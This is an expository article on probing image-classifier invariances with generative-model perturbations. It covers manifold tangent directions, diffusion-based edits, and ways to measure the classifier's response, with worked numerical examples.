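# Generative-Model Perturbations for Probing the Invariances of Classifiers

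## What a classifier ignores, and why the choice of perturbation matters

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, and to do this it must ignore many differences between pictures. Two photographs of the same cup, one in morning light and one under a lamp, differ in nearly every pixel, yet both should be labeled "cup". A classifier's invariances are the changes to an image that leave its output the same. A neural network acquires most of its invariances in training, and nobody has a list of them afterwards, so researchers have to find them by changing images and measuring the response. The work described here makes those changes with a generative model, a second neural network trained to produce realistic images. Two older methods, random pixel noise and fixed edits such as rotation, leave much of the variation in real photographs untested.

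### Representation, invariance and fiber

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, write a classifier as two functions in sequence. The first turns the pixel values into a representation, a list of numbers usually read off just before the network's last layer. The second turns the representation into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The subject model, a term from *Show Me What You Don’t Know* (Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe, 2026), is the network under examination, whether a whole classifier or only the part that computes the representation. Below, φ stands for whichever part of the subject model the researcher is probing.

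The subject model is exactly invariant to a transformation t if φ(t(x)) = φ(x) for every image x. Real networks rarely meet that standard, since two photographs almost never produce exactly the same numbers. Approximate invariance is more useful because it only requires the two outputs to differ by no more than a stated tolerance. Invariance also depends on which output the researcher compares. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines it separately for an intermediate layer, the class scores and the final label. If two images agree at a layer, they agree at everything computed from it, but they can agree at a later stage without agreeing at an earlier one. For example, dimming the light might lower the score for "cup" from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the label, in which case the label is invariant but the scores are not.

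Sensitivity is the size of the change in φ divided by the size of the change in the input, so an invariance is a change with sensitivity at or near zero. Speicher and colleagues instead take the average distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, and divide it by the average distance between the representations of any two images in the dataset. A value near one means that the transformation moves the representation about as far as swapping in an unrelated image would.

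One can also start from the representation and collect every image that produces it. This set, {x : φ(x) = h}, is called the fiber of h, or the invariant set. Because a computer can hardly ever match h exactly, Rousselot and colleagues score a candidate image by its fiber loss, the squared distance between its representation and the target. Under mild regularity conditions, the dimension of a fiber equals the number of input values minus the number of independent directions in which φ responds. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the representation has 2,048 numbers, the fiber through a typical image has at least 148,480 dimensions. Every such network therefore ignores many kinds of change to its input. Most images in a fiber look like nothing recognizable, and the interesting ones are the small portion that look like photographs.

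A classifier should ignore only what is irrelevant to its task. Jacobsen and colleagues define relevance using an oracle, such as a human judge. A change to an image is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same, and semantic if the answer changes. Changing the light on the cup is a nuisance, while widening the cup and removing its handle until it becomes a bowl is semantic. For a system that estimates the time of day, the change in light would be semantic. A network with too little invariance changes its output in response to a nuisance, while one with too much gives the same output for the cup and the bowl. Images that exploit excessive invariance are called invariance-based adversarial examples.

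Making a classifier less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it more likely to ignore relevant ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defenses against oversensitivity made networks less accurate on images whose true class had changed. A high invariance score is therefore not evidence of a good classifier unless we also know what the classifier is invariant to.

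### The data manifold

A color image of 512 by 512 pixels is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions, as *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (2022) notes, and nearly all points in that space look like static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes drawing pixel values at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image, which would practically never happen. Yet anyone who has a photograph can deform it slightly and get another plausible photograph. The manifold hypothesis combines these observations. It holds that natural images lie on or near a smooth surface, the data manifold, whose dimension is far smaller than the number of pixels. That dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary.

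For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses 698 gray images of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the manifold should have three dimensions. Eight estimation methods gave answers from 3.5 to 25.7, most of them between 3.5 and 6. For handwritten images of the digit 1, with 784 pixels and an expected dimension of 8 to 11, the estimates ran from 7.9 to 84.7. Every estimate is well below the number of pixels, but the estimates vary too much for an exact figure to be reliable.

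The manifold hypothesis remains unproven. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls it controversial but cites considerable evidence for it. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that common image datasets are better described by several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions than by a single one. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) objects to the name because three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. That paper does accept a weaker claim, which is all that probing a classifier requires. The claim is that only some directions of change from a given image lead to other natural images, such as changing the background color rather than changing pixels at random.

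An on-manifold perturbation turns one plausible natural image into another, while an off-manifold perturbation makes the image implausible. This distinction is separate from the one between nuisance and semantic changes. Relighting the cup is a nuisance change and reshaping it into a bowl is a semantic one, but both are on-manifold.

### Noise and hand-chosen edits

The simplest probe adds a small random number to each pixel. It requires no knowledge of the images, but the manifold occupies so few of the available directions that almost all of the noise points away from it. The experiment therefore measures how the network responds to grain, and gives little information about whether it would recognize the cup from the other side. Adversarial perturbations replace the random change with a worst-case one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes the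 standard form, in which an algorithm looks for the pixel change, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the classifier's error. These perturbations expose oversensitivity very effectively, but the search does not keep the change on the manifold either.

Hand-chosen edits such as rotation, scaling and color shifts stay closer to real photographs. Engineers use the same edits for data augmentation, training a network on altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. The experimenter must choose the kind of edit and its range. Modas warns that training with rotations of up to 10 degrees may not make a network robust to larger ones, and a test that stops at 10 degrees would miss the failure.

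Speicher and colleagues applied this approach to images they built themselves, because ordinary datasets do not record how one picture differs from another and contain confounders (the huskies may all stand on snow). They pasted 61 photographed objects onto 867 backgrounds and applied 18 types of transformation. This gives full control, but only over transformations that one can "define through code". No short program can make a face look older or replace one breed of dog with another. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) examines the broader question of whether standard augmentations address the transformations that explain variation in real data.

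*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) presented an early and influential measure of this kind, which scores hidden units, the individual numbers that a network computes internally. The researchers set a threshold for each unit so that the unit "fires" on about 1% of random stimuli, which is its global firing rate G. They then found inputs that activate the unit almost maximally and transformed them by small amounts. The local firing rate L is the share of these transformed inputs on which the unit still fires, and the invariance score is L/G. With G at 0.01, the score cannot exceed 100. A unit that fires at everything scores only 1, because its global and local rates are equal. To score a whole network, the researchers averaged over the best-scoring units, reasoning that different units may be invariant to different things.

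The transformations came from synthetic striped patterns, which were shifted or turned, and from videos of natural scenes. In the videos, the transformed version of an image patch was the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, at sixty frames per second. Video extended the test to rotation in depth, which the patterns could not show, although the team still had to decide which motions to film. In stacked autoencoders, networks built from layers that each learn to reconstruct their input, invariance rose only modestly with depth, and the deeper networks were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation. Invariance rose much more in a convolutional deep belief network, an early design that pools neighboring responses. Between its first and second layers, the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3, and the score for shifts from 15.2 to 23.0.

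These networks date from 2009, and more recent papers have criticized the measure. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) considers firing thresholds of limited value for modern architectures. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the score assumes individual neurons specialize in particular invariances, and uses relative sensitivity instead.

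Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, addressed a different problem, how to compare distances across representations. Two representations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant offset carry the same information, but they can differ dramatically in how far apart they place the same two images. Comparing raw responses across networks, or even across layers, can therefore mislead, so they compared images instead. They took a picture and a transformed copy, such as one shifted sideways, and computed a sequence of images between the two whose representations follow the shortest possible path, a geodesic. Where several sequences qualified, they chose the one with the shortest path in pixels. If the representation handles shifts well, the sequence shows the picture sliding across gradually. This tests whether the representation turns the transformation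 into a nearly straight path (they call this linearization), which is a more general property than ignoring the transformation.

The geodesic test detects both faults. Raw pixels have no invariance, and their geodesic is a cross-fade in which both copies are visible. A representation that keeps only the strength of each spatial frequency ignores shifts but also far too much else, and its intermediate images contain components that have moved inconsistently. Hénaff and Simoncelli then tested VGG-16, a leading recognition network of the time, at its third pooling stage. It failed on a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees and an enlargement of 10%, and double exposures were visible in the images halfway along the geodesics.

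They attributed the failure to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region and then drops positions without smoothing first. When they replaced it with a smoother pooling operation, the sequences came close to the true transformations. They suggested that retraining with this change might also improve recognition, but did not report testing this. The diagnosis is specific, but it depended on having the true sequence for comparison, which restricts the method to transformations that the experimenter can generate or film.

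### How generative models produce images

A generative model can avoid both limits. Most turn a vector of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. A small change to the code produces a slightly different image, which is still a plausible photograph if the model is good. The researcher doesn't have to specify beforehand how the image should change. To start from a real photograph, the researcher needs to find a code that reproduces it. This is called inversion, and its difficulty depends on the kind of model.

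A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random latent codes, often a few hundred numbers long, into images. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator produces each image in a single pass, without the discriminator. A standard GAN cannot map a photograph back to a latent code, so this inversion requires a separate search or an additional network, and the image generated from the recovered code usually doesn't match the photograph exactly.

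An autoencoder has a built-in way to get from an image back to a code. Its encoder compresses the image into a short code, its decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that a plain autoencoder is not a generative model, because codes that the encoder never produces may decode to images off the manifold. The variational autoencoder addresses this by pushing the codes toward a known distribution, from which new codes can be drawn.

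Normalizing flows consist entirely of reversible steps, so every image has exactly one code, and inversion is exact up to rounding. A flow also gives the probability density of an image, which is the density of its code divided by the factor by which the generator stretches volume at that point. But the code of a standard flow must have as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so the design does not confine the flow's outputs to a low-dimensional surface.

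A diffusion model learns to remove varying amounts of noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The initial noise can serve as the latent code. Latent diffusion models save computation by running this process on an autoencoder's codes. At any step, the model can also estimate the finished image, and Rousselot and colleagues use that estimate to steer the remaining steps toward a chosen representation.

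Some of these models approximate the manifold better than others. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that diffusion models and some GANs produce better images because they can learn low-dimensional structure, which variational autoencoders and ordinary flows handle poorly. A probe is only as natural as the images its generator produces. Within that limit, a researcher can investigate which natural variations in photographs a network ignores and whether another network of similar accuracy ignores the same ones, questions that noise and a fixed list of edits leave unanswered.

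## How a generative model supplies perturbation directions

A generative probe starts from a photograph, say the cup on its table. The researcher inverts the photograph to a latent code z, adds a small vector v, and runs the generator G on both codes. The subject model φ then processes the two resulting images, G(z) and G(z + v). If the images differ visibly but φ gives nearly the same output, the researcher has found a change that the subject model ignores. The researcher compares G(z + v) with G(z) rather than with the photograph because inversion is usually imperfect, and the reconstruction error would otherwise be mixed up with the effect of v.

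Only flows reconstruct a photograph without error. For a GAN, researchers usually search for the code z that minimizes the squared difference between G(z) and the photograph, and the result often lacks fine details. An autoencoder loses whatever its short code cannot hold. For a diffusion model, researchers can run a deterministic form of denoising in reverse, which is called DDIM inversion. This recovers a noise vector for the photograph, with some error because the process moves in finite steps.

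### Small steps and the generator's Jacobian

Suppose the code has k numbers and the image has n pixel values. The generator's Jacobian at z, written J_G(z), is a table with n rows and k columns. Each column records how fast every pixel value changes as one entry of the code increases. For a small step v,

G(z + v) ≈ G(z) + J_G(z)v,

so the image change is J_G(z)v, a weighted sum of the columns with the entries of v as weights. Every small change the generator can make at z is a combination of these k image-sized patterns, which therefore span the tangent directions. (If some columns are combinations of others, there are fewer than k independent directions.) *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) estimates each column by raising one entry of the code slightly, decoding, and subtracting the original image. Automatic differentiation can also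 compute J_G(z)v without building the whole table.

The approximation gets worse as the step grows, because the manifold curves. For example, a generator that makes two-pixel images with G(z) = (cos z, sin z) has a circle as its manifold. At z = 0 the Jacobian is the single column (0, 1). A step of 0.1 gives the image (0.995, 0.0998), while the Jacobian approximation gives (1, 0.1), an error of 0.005. A step of 1 gives (0.54, 0.84), while the approximation gives (1, 1), an error of nearly half the step's length. For larger steps the researcher has to compute G(z + v) directly.

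### Projecting a pixel change onto the tangent directions

The Jacobian J = J_G(z) can also be used to split any pixel change w, such as random noise or an adversarial perturbation, into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The on-manifold part is Jv*, the combination of J's columns closest to w. Least squares gives the latent step v* = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀw. The off-manifold part, w − Jv*, is perpendicular to every tangent direction.

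A singular value decomposition of J gives the same projection more conveniently. It produces k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span the columns, and singular values that measure how much the generator stretches each direction. The projection of w is the sum of (uᵢ · w)uᵢ over all k vectors. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that these vectors span the tangent space of the data when an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. For a real autoencoder, the paper treats the vectors with the largest singular values as a good approximation.

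In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder with 10-number codes on handwritten digits, then used its decoder to generate a new dataset of 32-by-32 images. The decoder defines the manifold these images lie on, so the tangent space at each image can be computed exactly. They trained a classifier on the images and projected its gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the class score, onto the tangent space. The tangent part was structured, and for one image of a 3 it was negative in the regions that would complete an 8. The rest of the gradient was unrelated spots.

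That contrast is weak evidence about the classifier. Bordt and colleagues point out that the tangent part of any vector, even a random one, has recognizable structure because it consists entirely of patterns that the generator can produce. It is more useful to compare how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space with how much of a random vector does.

### How much of random noise is on-manifold

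For a random unit vector in n dimensions, the squared entries add up to one, and since no direction is favored, each averages 1/n. If we rotate the axes so that k of them span the tangent space, the squared length in that space averages k/n. With k = 24 and n = 784, this is about 3%, so on average about 97% of the squared length of random pixel noise is off-manifold. The standard deviation across draws is about 0.9 percentage points.

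Bordt and colleagues report lengths rather than squared lengths, so their baseline is √(k/n), which would be 17.5% here. The baseline also depends on image resolution. When they enlarged their digits from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, the digits still varied in 10 ways, but k/n fell from about 1% to 0.015%. If k is close to n, almost any vector lies in the "tangent space" and the measure is uninformative. This happens with flows and diffusion models, whose codes are as long as the image. A flow's Jacobian is square and invertible, so projecting onto its columns leaves every pixel change unaltered. The researcher then has to work out which of the n directions produce natural variation.

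The figure of 24 comes from an experiment by Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a velocity for every point and time. A point of random noise becomes an image by following these velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. The team trained such a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. They then took a starting noise vector, whose typical length is 28, and added random vectors of length 2. They ran the original and perturbed vectors to t = 0.99 and subtracted the original image from each perturbed one. All eight perturbed images they show are valid digits, and the differences follow the edges of the strokes.

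To count the directions of change, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance each explains. The effective rank, here the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, was 24, compared with 181 when they perturbed the process at t = 0.75 instead.

A theorem in the same paper explains the difference. A small perturbation at time t₀ has a part tangent to the manifold at the final image and a part perpendicular to it. By time t, the perpendicular part has shrunk to (1 − t)/(1 − t₀) of its original size, while the tangent part approaches a nonzero limit. At t = 0.99, about 1% of the perpendicular part of an early perturbation remains, compared with 4% for one made at t = 0.75. The theorem assumes infinitesimal perturbations and an ideal pairing of noise with images that real training only approximates, so the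 experiment supports the general pattern but not the exact rates.

An effective rank of 24 means that a few directions account for most of the variation these perturbations produced, but the manifold of digits may have more or fewer than 24 dimensions. PCA gives less weight to directions in which the generator moves the image only slightly, so some tangent directions can fall below the 95% cutoff. Curvature can raise the count, because a finite step along a curved path changes the image in more than one direction. The rank also depends on the number of perturbations. The analysis must have used more than the eight shown, since eight displacements cannot have a rank of 24, but the description of the experiment does not give the number.

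The choice of rank measure also makes a large difference. If a set of displacements has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, its ordinary rank is 10, its effective rank at 95% is 5, and its stable rank is only 1.09. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses stable rank to estimate the dimension of image datasets from a diffusion model.

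Fukumizu and colleagues made their own count by examining how strongly the velocities compress each direction around a digit 4 near the end of generation. About 100 directions stood out as barely compressed, and a digit 7 gave a similar number. Using 100 instead of 24 raises the on-manifold share of random noise from 3% to 13%, and even 181 gives only 23%. The exact share is uncertain, but pixel noise is mostly off-manifold for all three counts.

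Random steps in the latent space have a related weakness when the code is as long as the image. In a second experiment, on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072), the same team added random vectors of length 0.55 to the starting noise, and the generated images barely changed. They then added vectors of the same length along the leading singular directions of the whole map from noise to image, which altered the shape of an airplane or the front of a car. The effect faded for directions with smaller singular values. Someone who probed a classifier with only the random steps could conclude that it was highly invariant when the images had hardly changed.

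This is less of a problem for GANs and autoencoders with low-dimensional codes, but their generators also stretch some directions more than others, so steps of equal length in the code can produce very unequal changes in the image. Adding noise to a code also tends to give it a larger norm than the codes used to train the generator, unless the researcher uses a form of noise that preserves their distribution.

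### Moving between two samples

A researcher can also use the difference between two generated images, G(z₂) − G(z₁), as the direction of change. If the images are very similar, this is close to a tangent direction. Otherwise, it generally points off the manifold. On the circle above, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the first point at 45 degrees to the tangent, so half of its squared length is perpendicular to the circle. Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies well inside the circle. Similarly, moving in a straight line from one photograph to another produces a cross-fade between them.

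Moving in a straight line between the codes usually works better in a GAN or an autoencoder, since every point on the line decodes to an output of the generator. It fails in a diffusion model because the average of two independent noise vectors is only about 71% as long as either of them, and Saito and Matsubara (2025) note in *Be Tangential to Manifold* that such shortened vectors produce images without fine detail. Following an arc instead preserves the length, but in their example with C-shaped data the arc still leaves the manifold.

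Saito and Matsubara's alternative uses the score, which a diffusion model learns. At each noise level, the score at a noisy image is the gradient of the log probability density, so it points toward more probable images. Close to the manifold, it points mainly back toward the manifold. It changes very little when an image moves a short distance along the manifold, but a lot when the image moves off it. Small singular values of the score's Jacobian therefore mark tangent directions, and large ones mark perpendicular directions, the reverse of the generator's Jacobian.

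One method connects two photographs by converting both to noisy images at an intermediate noise level and placing a series of points between them. It then adjusts the points to minimize the total squared change in the score from each point to the next, and denoises them. The resulting sequences looked more natural than those of existing methods on synthetic data, photographs and video frames. Earlier methods that steered the path toward high probability density tended to produce over-smoothed images, since the most probable images often contain the least detail. The new method's main disadvantage is that it needs a separate optimization for each pair of images.

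The noise level also matters. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of measure, reports poor results with no noise and attributes them to a very rugged score, probably because the model has memorized individual training images. Tangent directions computed at too low a noise level could therefore reflect the training set rather than how natural images vary.

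### Partial noising and text prompts

Diffusion models also make it possible to perturb a photograph without finding a code for it. The researcher adds a limited amount of noise and lets the model remove it. If x₀ is the photograph and η is Gaussian noise, the noisy image at level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) η,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t rises to its maximum, T. The model fills in whatever the noise has destroyed, so t controls the size of the change.

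Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, applied this method to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. At low noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. At around half the maximum noise level, the class changed abruptly. Some details survived the change of class. For example, one car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights. A probe's perturbations are therefore mostly nuisance changes below this threshold and semantic changes above it.

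The threshold is an average over many images, and it depends on the classifier used to measure it. Sclocchi and colleagues located it by comparing the class scores that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, gave to the original and regenerated images. ResNets, an older family of networks, showed the same qualitative pattern. But testing whether a model wrongly ignores a change of class requires an independent way to determine the class, because networks with the same weakness would all miss the same changes.

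Repeating the process many times at low noise moves an image further in small steps. Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, ran 100 rounds on each of 20 ImageNet photographs. With noise at a tenth of the maximum, the representations in ConvNeXt's early layers quickly stopped resembling those of the original image, while those in its deep layers stayed similar for much longer. At eight tenths, both changed quickly, the deep layers slightly faster. So the noise level influences what kind of feature changes as well as how much the image changes.

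Small steps may also never reach some natural images. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this problem in an artificial language, where changing one symbol at a time could leave the process trapped among a small group of valid sentences. Larger steps escaped the group but were too coarse to explore around a particular example. Long chains also accumulate the model's errors. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on real text, the output degenerated after the model had made about 300 replacements in passages of 128 words or word fragments.

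Partial noising leaves the direction of change to chance, whereas a text prompt lets the researcher request a particular change, such as a different breed of dog. The model denoises the image while conditioned on the prompt, and classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's influence. Guidance can also steer the image toward a target representation instead of a text. Text prompts bring back part of the problem with hand-chosen edits, because the researcher has to think of the change and describe it in words.

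Strong guidance can also push images off the manifold. Saito and Matsubara correct for this with the Jacobian of the score. If Δs is the guidance at some step and J_s is the score's Jacobian, they replace Δs with an approximate solution Δŝ of

(I + λJ_sᵀJ_s)Δŝ = Δs,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In a direction with singular value σ, this divides the guidance by 1 + λσ². Tangent directions have small σ and pass through almost unchanged, while perpendicular directions shrink. The correction improved a standard measure of image quality and preserved the match between image and text. An uncorrected edit is a risky probe, since a change in the classifier's output might come from the off-manifold part of the guidance rather than from the requested change.

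### Whether diffusion models recover the manifold

All of these methods assume that the model has learned where natural images lie. The case for this is clearest when the data lie on a flat surface, because the score then splits exactly into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, as *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows. The perpendicular part points back to the surface, and its magnitude is the distance to the surface divided by the noise variance, so it dominates as the noise goes to zero. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses this to find tangent directions on curved manifolds. It collects the scores at many slightly noisy copies of one image. These scores together span the perpendicular directions, and the remaining directions are tangent. In practice the tangent directions have small singular values rather than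 zeros, so the researcher has to look for a gap between the small values and the large ones.

A trained model only approximates the score, and its errors could leave the generated images off the manifold. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (Alieva, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this need not happen, even when the errors are large. For the most common sampling process, the generated image still converges to the manifold if the error is at most half the size of the true score at every point. Its distance from the manifold shrinks roughly with the square root of the time remaining. In a version with discrete steps, the error only has to be smaller than the true score, and the distance falls exponentially with the number of steps. The model may still generate some kinds of image too often and others too rarely, which could bias estimates of how often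 a classifier fails.

The allowed error is relative to the size of the true score, which makes the condition stricter than it sounds. Wherever the true score is zero, the learned score must be zero too, and with an error of one half it can never point more than 30 degrees away from the true direction. The theorem therefore assumes that the model already captures the manifold's location well, and does not establish whether a network trained on a finite set of photographs meets this condition. The proof also requires a smooth manifold of a single dimension and a sampling process that adds fresh noise as it runs, so the theorem does not cover DDIM inversion, which adds none.

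*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on finite data. A model that minimized its training error perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so its ability to generate new ones must come from some imprecision in the score. The paper represents this imprecision as a smoothing of the score and shows that the smoothing spreads the generated images along the manifold, exactly if the manifold is flat and approximately if it is curved. Smoothing the probability density directly would instead spread the images into the space around the manifold.

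However, many manifolds can fit the same finite set of images. When Farghly and colleagues smoothed the score in different ways, the same training points produced images on different surfaces. The tangent directions at a photograph therefore depend partly on how the generator was designed and trained, especially where training images are sparse. Two generators trained on the same photographs could supply different perturbations of the same cup, so an invariance found with both is better supported than an invariance found with only one.

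## How the classifier's response is measured

The researcher has to express the difference between the subject model's responses to G(z) and G(z + v) as a number. Four measures are common: the share of decisions that change, the change in the class scores, the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, and the distance between the two internal representations. Different measures can give different rankings of the same changes or the same networks.

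### Decisions, scores and representations

The researcher finds the share of changed decisions by perturbing many images and counting how often the label differs from that of the unperturbed image. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, instead count how often the label is correct. A cup labeled "bowl" both before and after the perturbation is therefore an error in their latent robustness scores, but an unchanged decision in the simpler count. Neither count includes changes in the output too small to switch the label. Both also depend on the starting images, because a tiny change can switch the label of an image near the boundary between two classes.

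Class scores register smaller changes, but converting them to probabilities hides some of the difference. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin, the difference between the two raw scores. A perturbation that halves the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the leading class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Raw scores avoid this problem, but their scale is arbitrary. Doubling all of them makes the network look twice as sensitive without changing any decision.

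The change in a single score is a convenient way to find which parts of the latent code matter. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) uses a latent space called StyleSpace, whose coordinates tend to control separate attributes such as shape, thickness and orientation. For each generated image, the method computes how fast the true class's score changes with each coordinate. It then averages these rates over many images and ranks the coordinates by how strongly they lower the score. A coordinate that lowers the score in half the images and raises it in the other half would average out to about zero, so the ranking can miss it. The method also allows averaging within each class, which reduces this risk.

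A divergence compares the probabilities of all the classes at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between original probabilities pᵢ and new probabilities qᵢ is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. Suppose dimming the light lowers "cup" from 0.95 to 0.80 and raises "bowl" from 0.05 to 0.20. The divergence is 0.094, or 0.140 if the researcher swaps p and q, so the order has to stay the same throughout an experiment. Another change that lowers "cup" from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises "bowl" from 0.45 to 0.55 has a divergence of only 0.020, but it switches the label. Ranking the two changes by divergence therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by whether the label switches.

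Distances between representations can reveal changes that the final layer discards, but the results depend on how distance is defined. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) rotated each image in steps of 45 degrees and measured how far the eight representations lay from their average. Like Speicher and colleagues, they divided the result by the average distance between the representations of different images. They then compared conventional convolutional networks with networks whose layers have rotation built into their design, training ten copies of each on randomly rotated digits. Both types were more than 98% accurate. The networks with built-in rotation were more invariant by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

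The normalization may explain part of this reversal. Without it, the networks with built-in rotation were more invariant by cosine similarity too. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that these networks may place rotated copies of an image closer together, while the conventional networks are better at spreading different images apart. Some results are the same for both distances. In a test with mirrored photographs, SimCLR, whose training explicitly rewards similar representations for an image and its altered copies, was the most invariant of four networks by both measures.

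The same experiments show that a low response can mislead. Untrained networks with random weights were less invariant to rotation than either trained type when measured by representation distance, but the most invariant when measured by the KL divergence of their outputs. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. A small divergence is therefore informative only if the network responds to other changes, such as replacing the cup with a dog.

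Measuring more than one layer also helps researchers find where an invariance arises. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* proposes a variance-based measure for this that works for individual units as well as whole layers. In Kvinge and colleagues' conventional networks, rotation invariance seemed to come from the final layers.

### The combined Jacobian

For small steps, the researcher can calculate the response to every possible v at once. The classifier's Jacobian, J_f, records how fast each output number changes with each pixel value. Since the image change is approximately J_G v,

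φ(G(z + v)) − φ(G(z)) ≈ J_f J_G v.

The matrix product J_f J_G maps a latent step directly to the classifier's response. The classifier's outputs have to be scores or representation values, because a label stays constant until it switches and so has no useful derivative.

A singular value decomposition of J_f J_G gives a set of perpendicular unit steps in the latent space. The singular value of each step is the size of the response it produces, so steps with large singular values are natural variations that change the network's output strongly, while those with small ones barely affect it. With 10 class scores and a latent code of 100 numbers, the matrix is 10 by 100, so at least 90 perpendicular steps produce no response to first order. Longer steps in the same directions may still produce one.

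A small example shows what this adds to a noise test. Suppose images have three coordinates and natural images fill the plane of the first two. The generator copies its two-number code into those coordinates and sets the third to zero. Classifier A's score is 3x₁ + 4x₃, and classifier B's is 5x₂. For random noise of length one, the average squared response is a third of the sum of the squared weights, or 25/3 for both classifiers. The root-mean-square response is therefore 5/√3, or about 2.89, in both cases, so the noise test does not distinguish them.

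A and B respond very differently on the manifold. J_f J_G is (3, 0) for A and (0, 5) for B, so random unit steps in the plane give root-mean-square responses of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and 5/√2 ≈ 3.54. A responds only to natural variation in the first coordinate, and B only to natural variation in the second. A also has 16/25, or 64%, of its squared weight on the third coordinate, which never varies in natural images, and the noise test detects neither this nor the differences on the manifold.

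Real classifiers may have even more of their sensitivity off the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies methods that use a generator to reconstruct images like those a classifier learned from. "Inversion" here does not mean finding a photograph's code. The paper finds that the gradient of the classifier's loss aligns with the generator's tangent space only slightly better than random vectors do. This suggests that most of the classifier's response to small pixel changes is to changes the generator cannot make. Some of those changes may be natural ones that the generator never learned, so the result is only an upper limit on the off-manifold share.

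### Matching the size of the perturbations

Larger changes usually produce larger responses, so comparing a network's sensitivity to relighting a cup with its sensitivity to turning it requires changes of equal size. Equal latent steps don't achieve this. If the generator in the example stretched its first coordinate by a factor of two, J_f J_G would become (6, 0) for A and remain (0, 5) for B, and random unit steps in the code would give responses of 4.24 and 3.54. A would then appear more sensitive than B, although neither classifier had changed.

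Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much latent steps of equal length differ in their effect on the image in several GANs. They used the early layers of a pretrained recognition network to approximate how different two images look to a person, and calculated the Jacobian J from the latent code to those layers. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which are the squared singular values of J, spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the most effective step of a given length changed the image at least about 300 times as much as the least effective one.

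Random steps hide this inequality because each mixes many directions. Wang and Ponce prove that, with an n-number code, the variance of the squared rate of change across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the eigenvalues. For a code of 256 numbers, that is less than 1%. They also showed image changes to 185 people. Only 48.5% reported seeing any change along the least effective directions, compared with 93.5% along the most effective ones, even though the latter steps were 5 to 10 times smaller.

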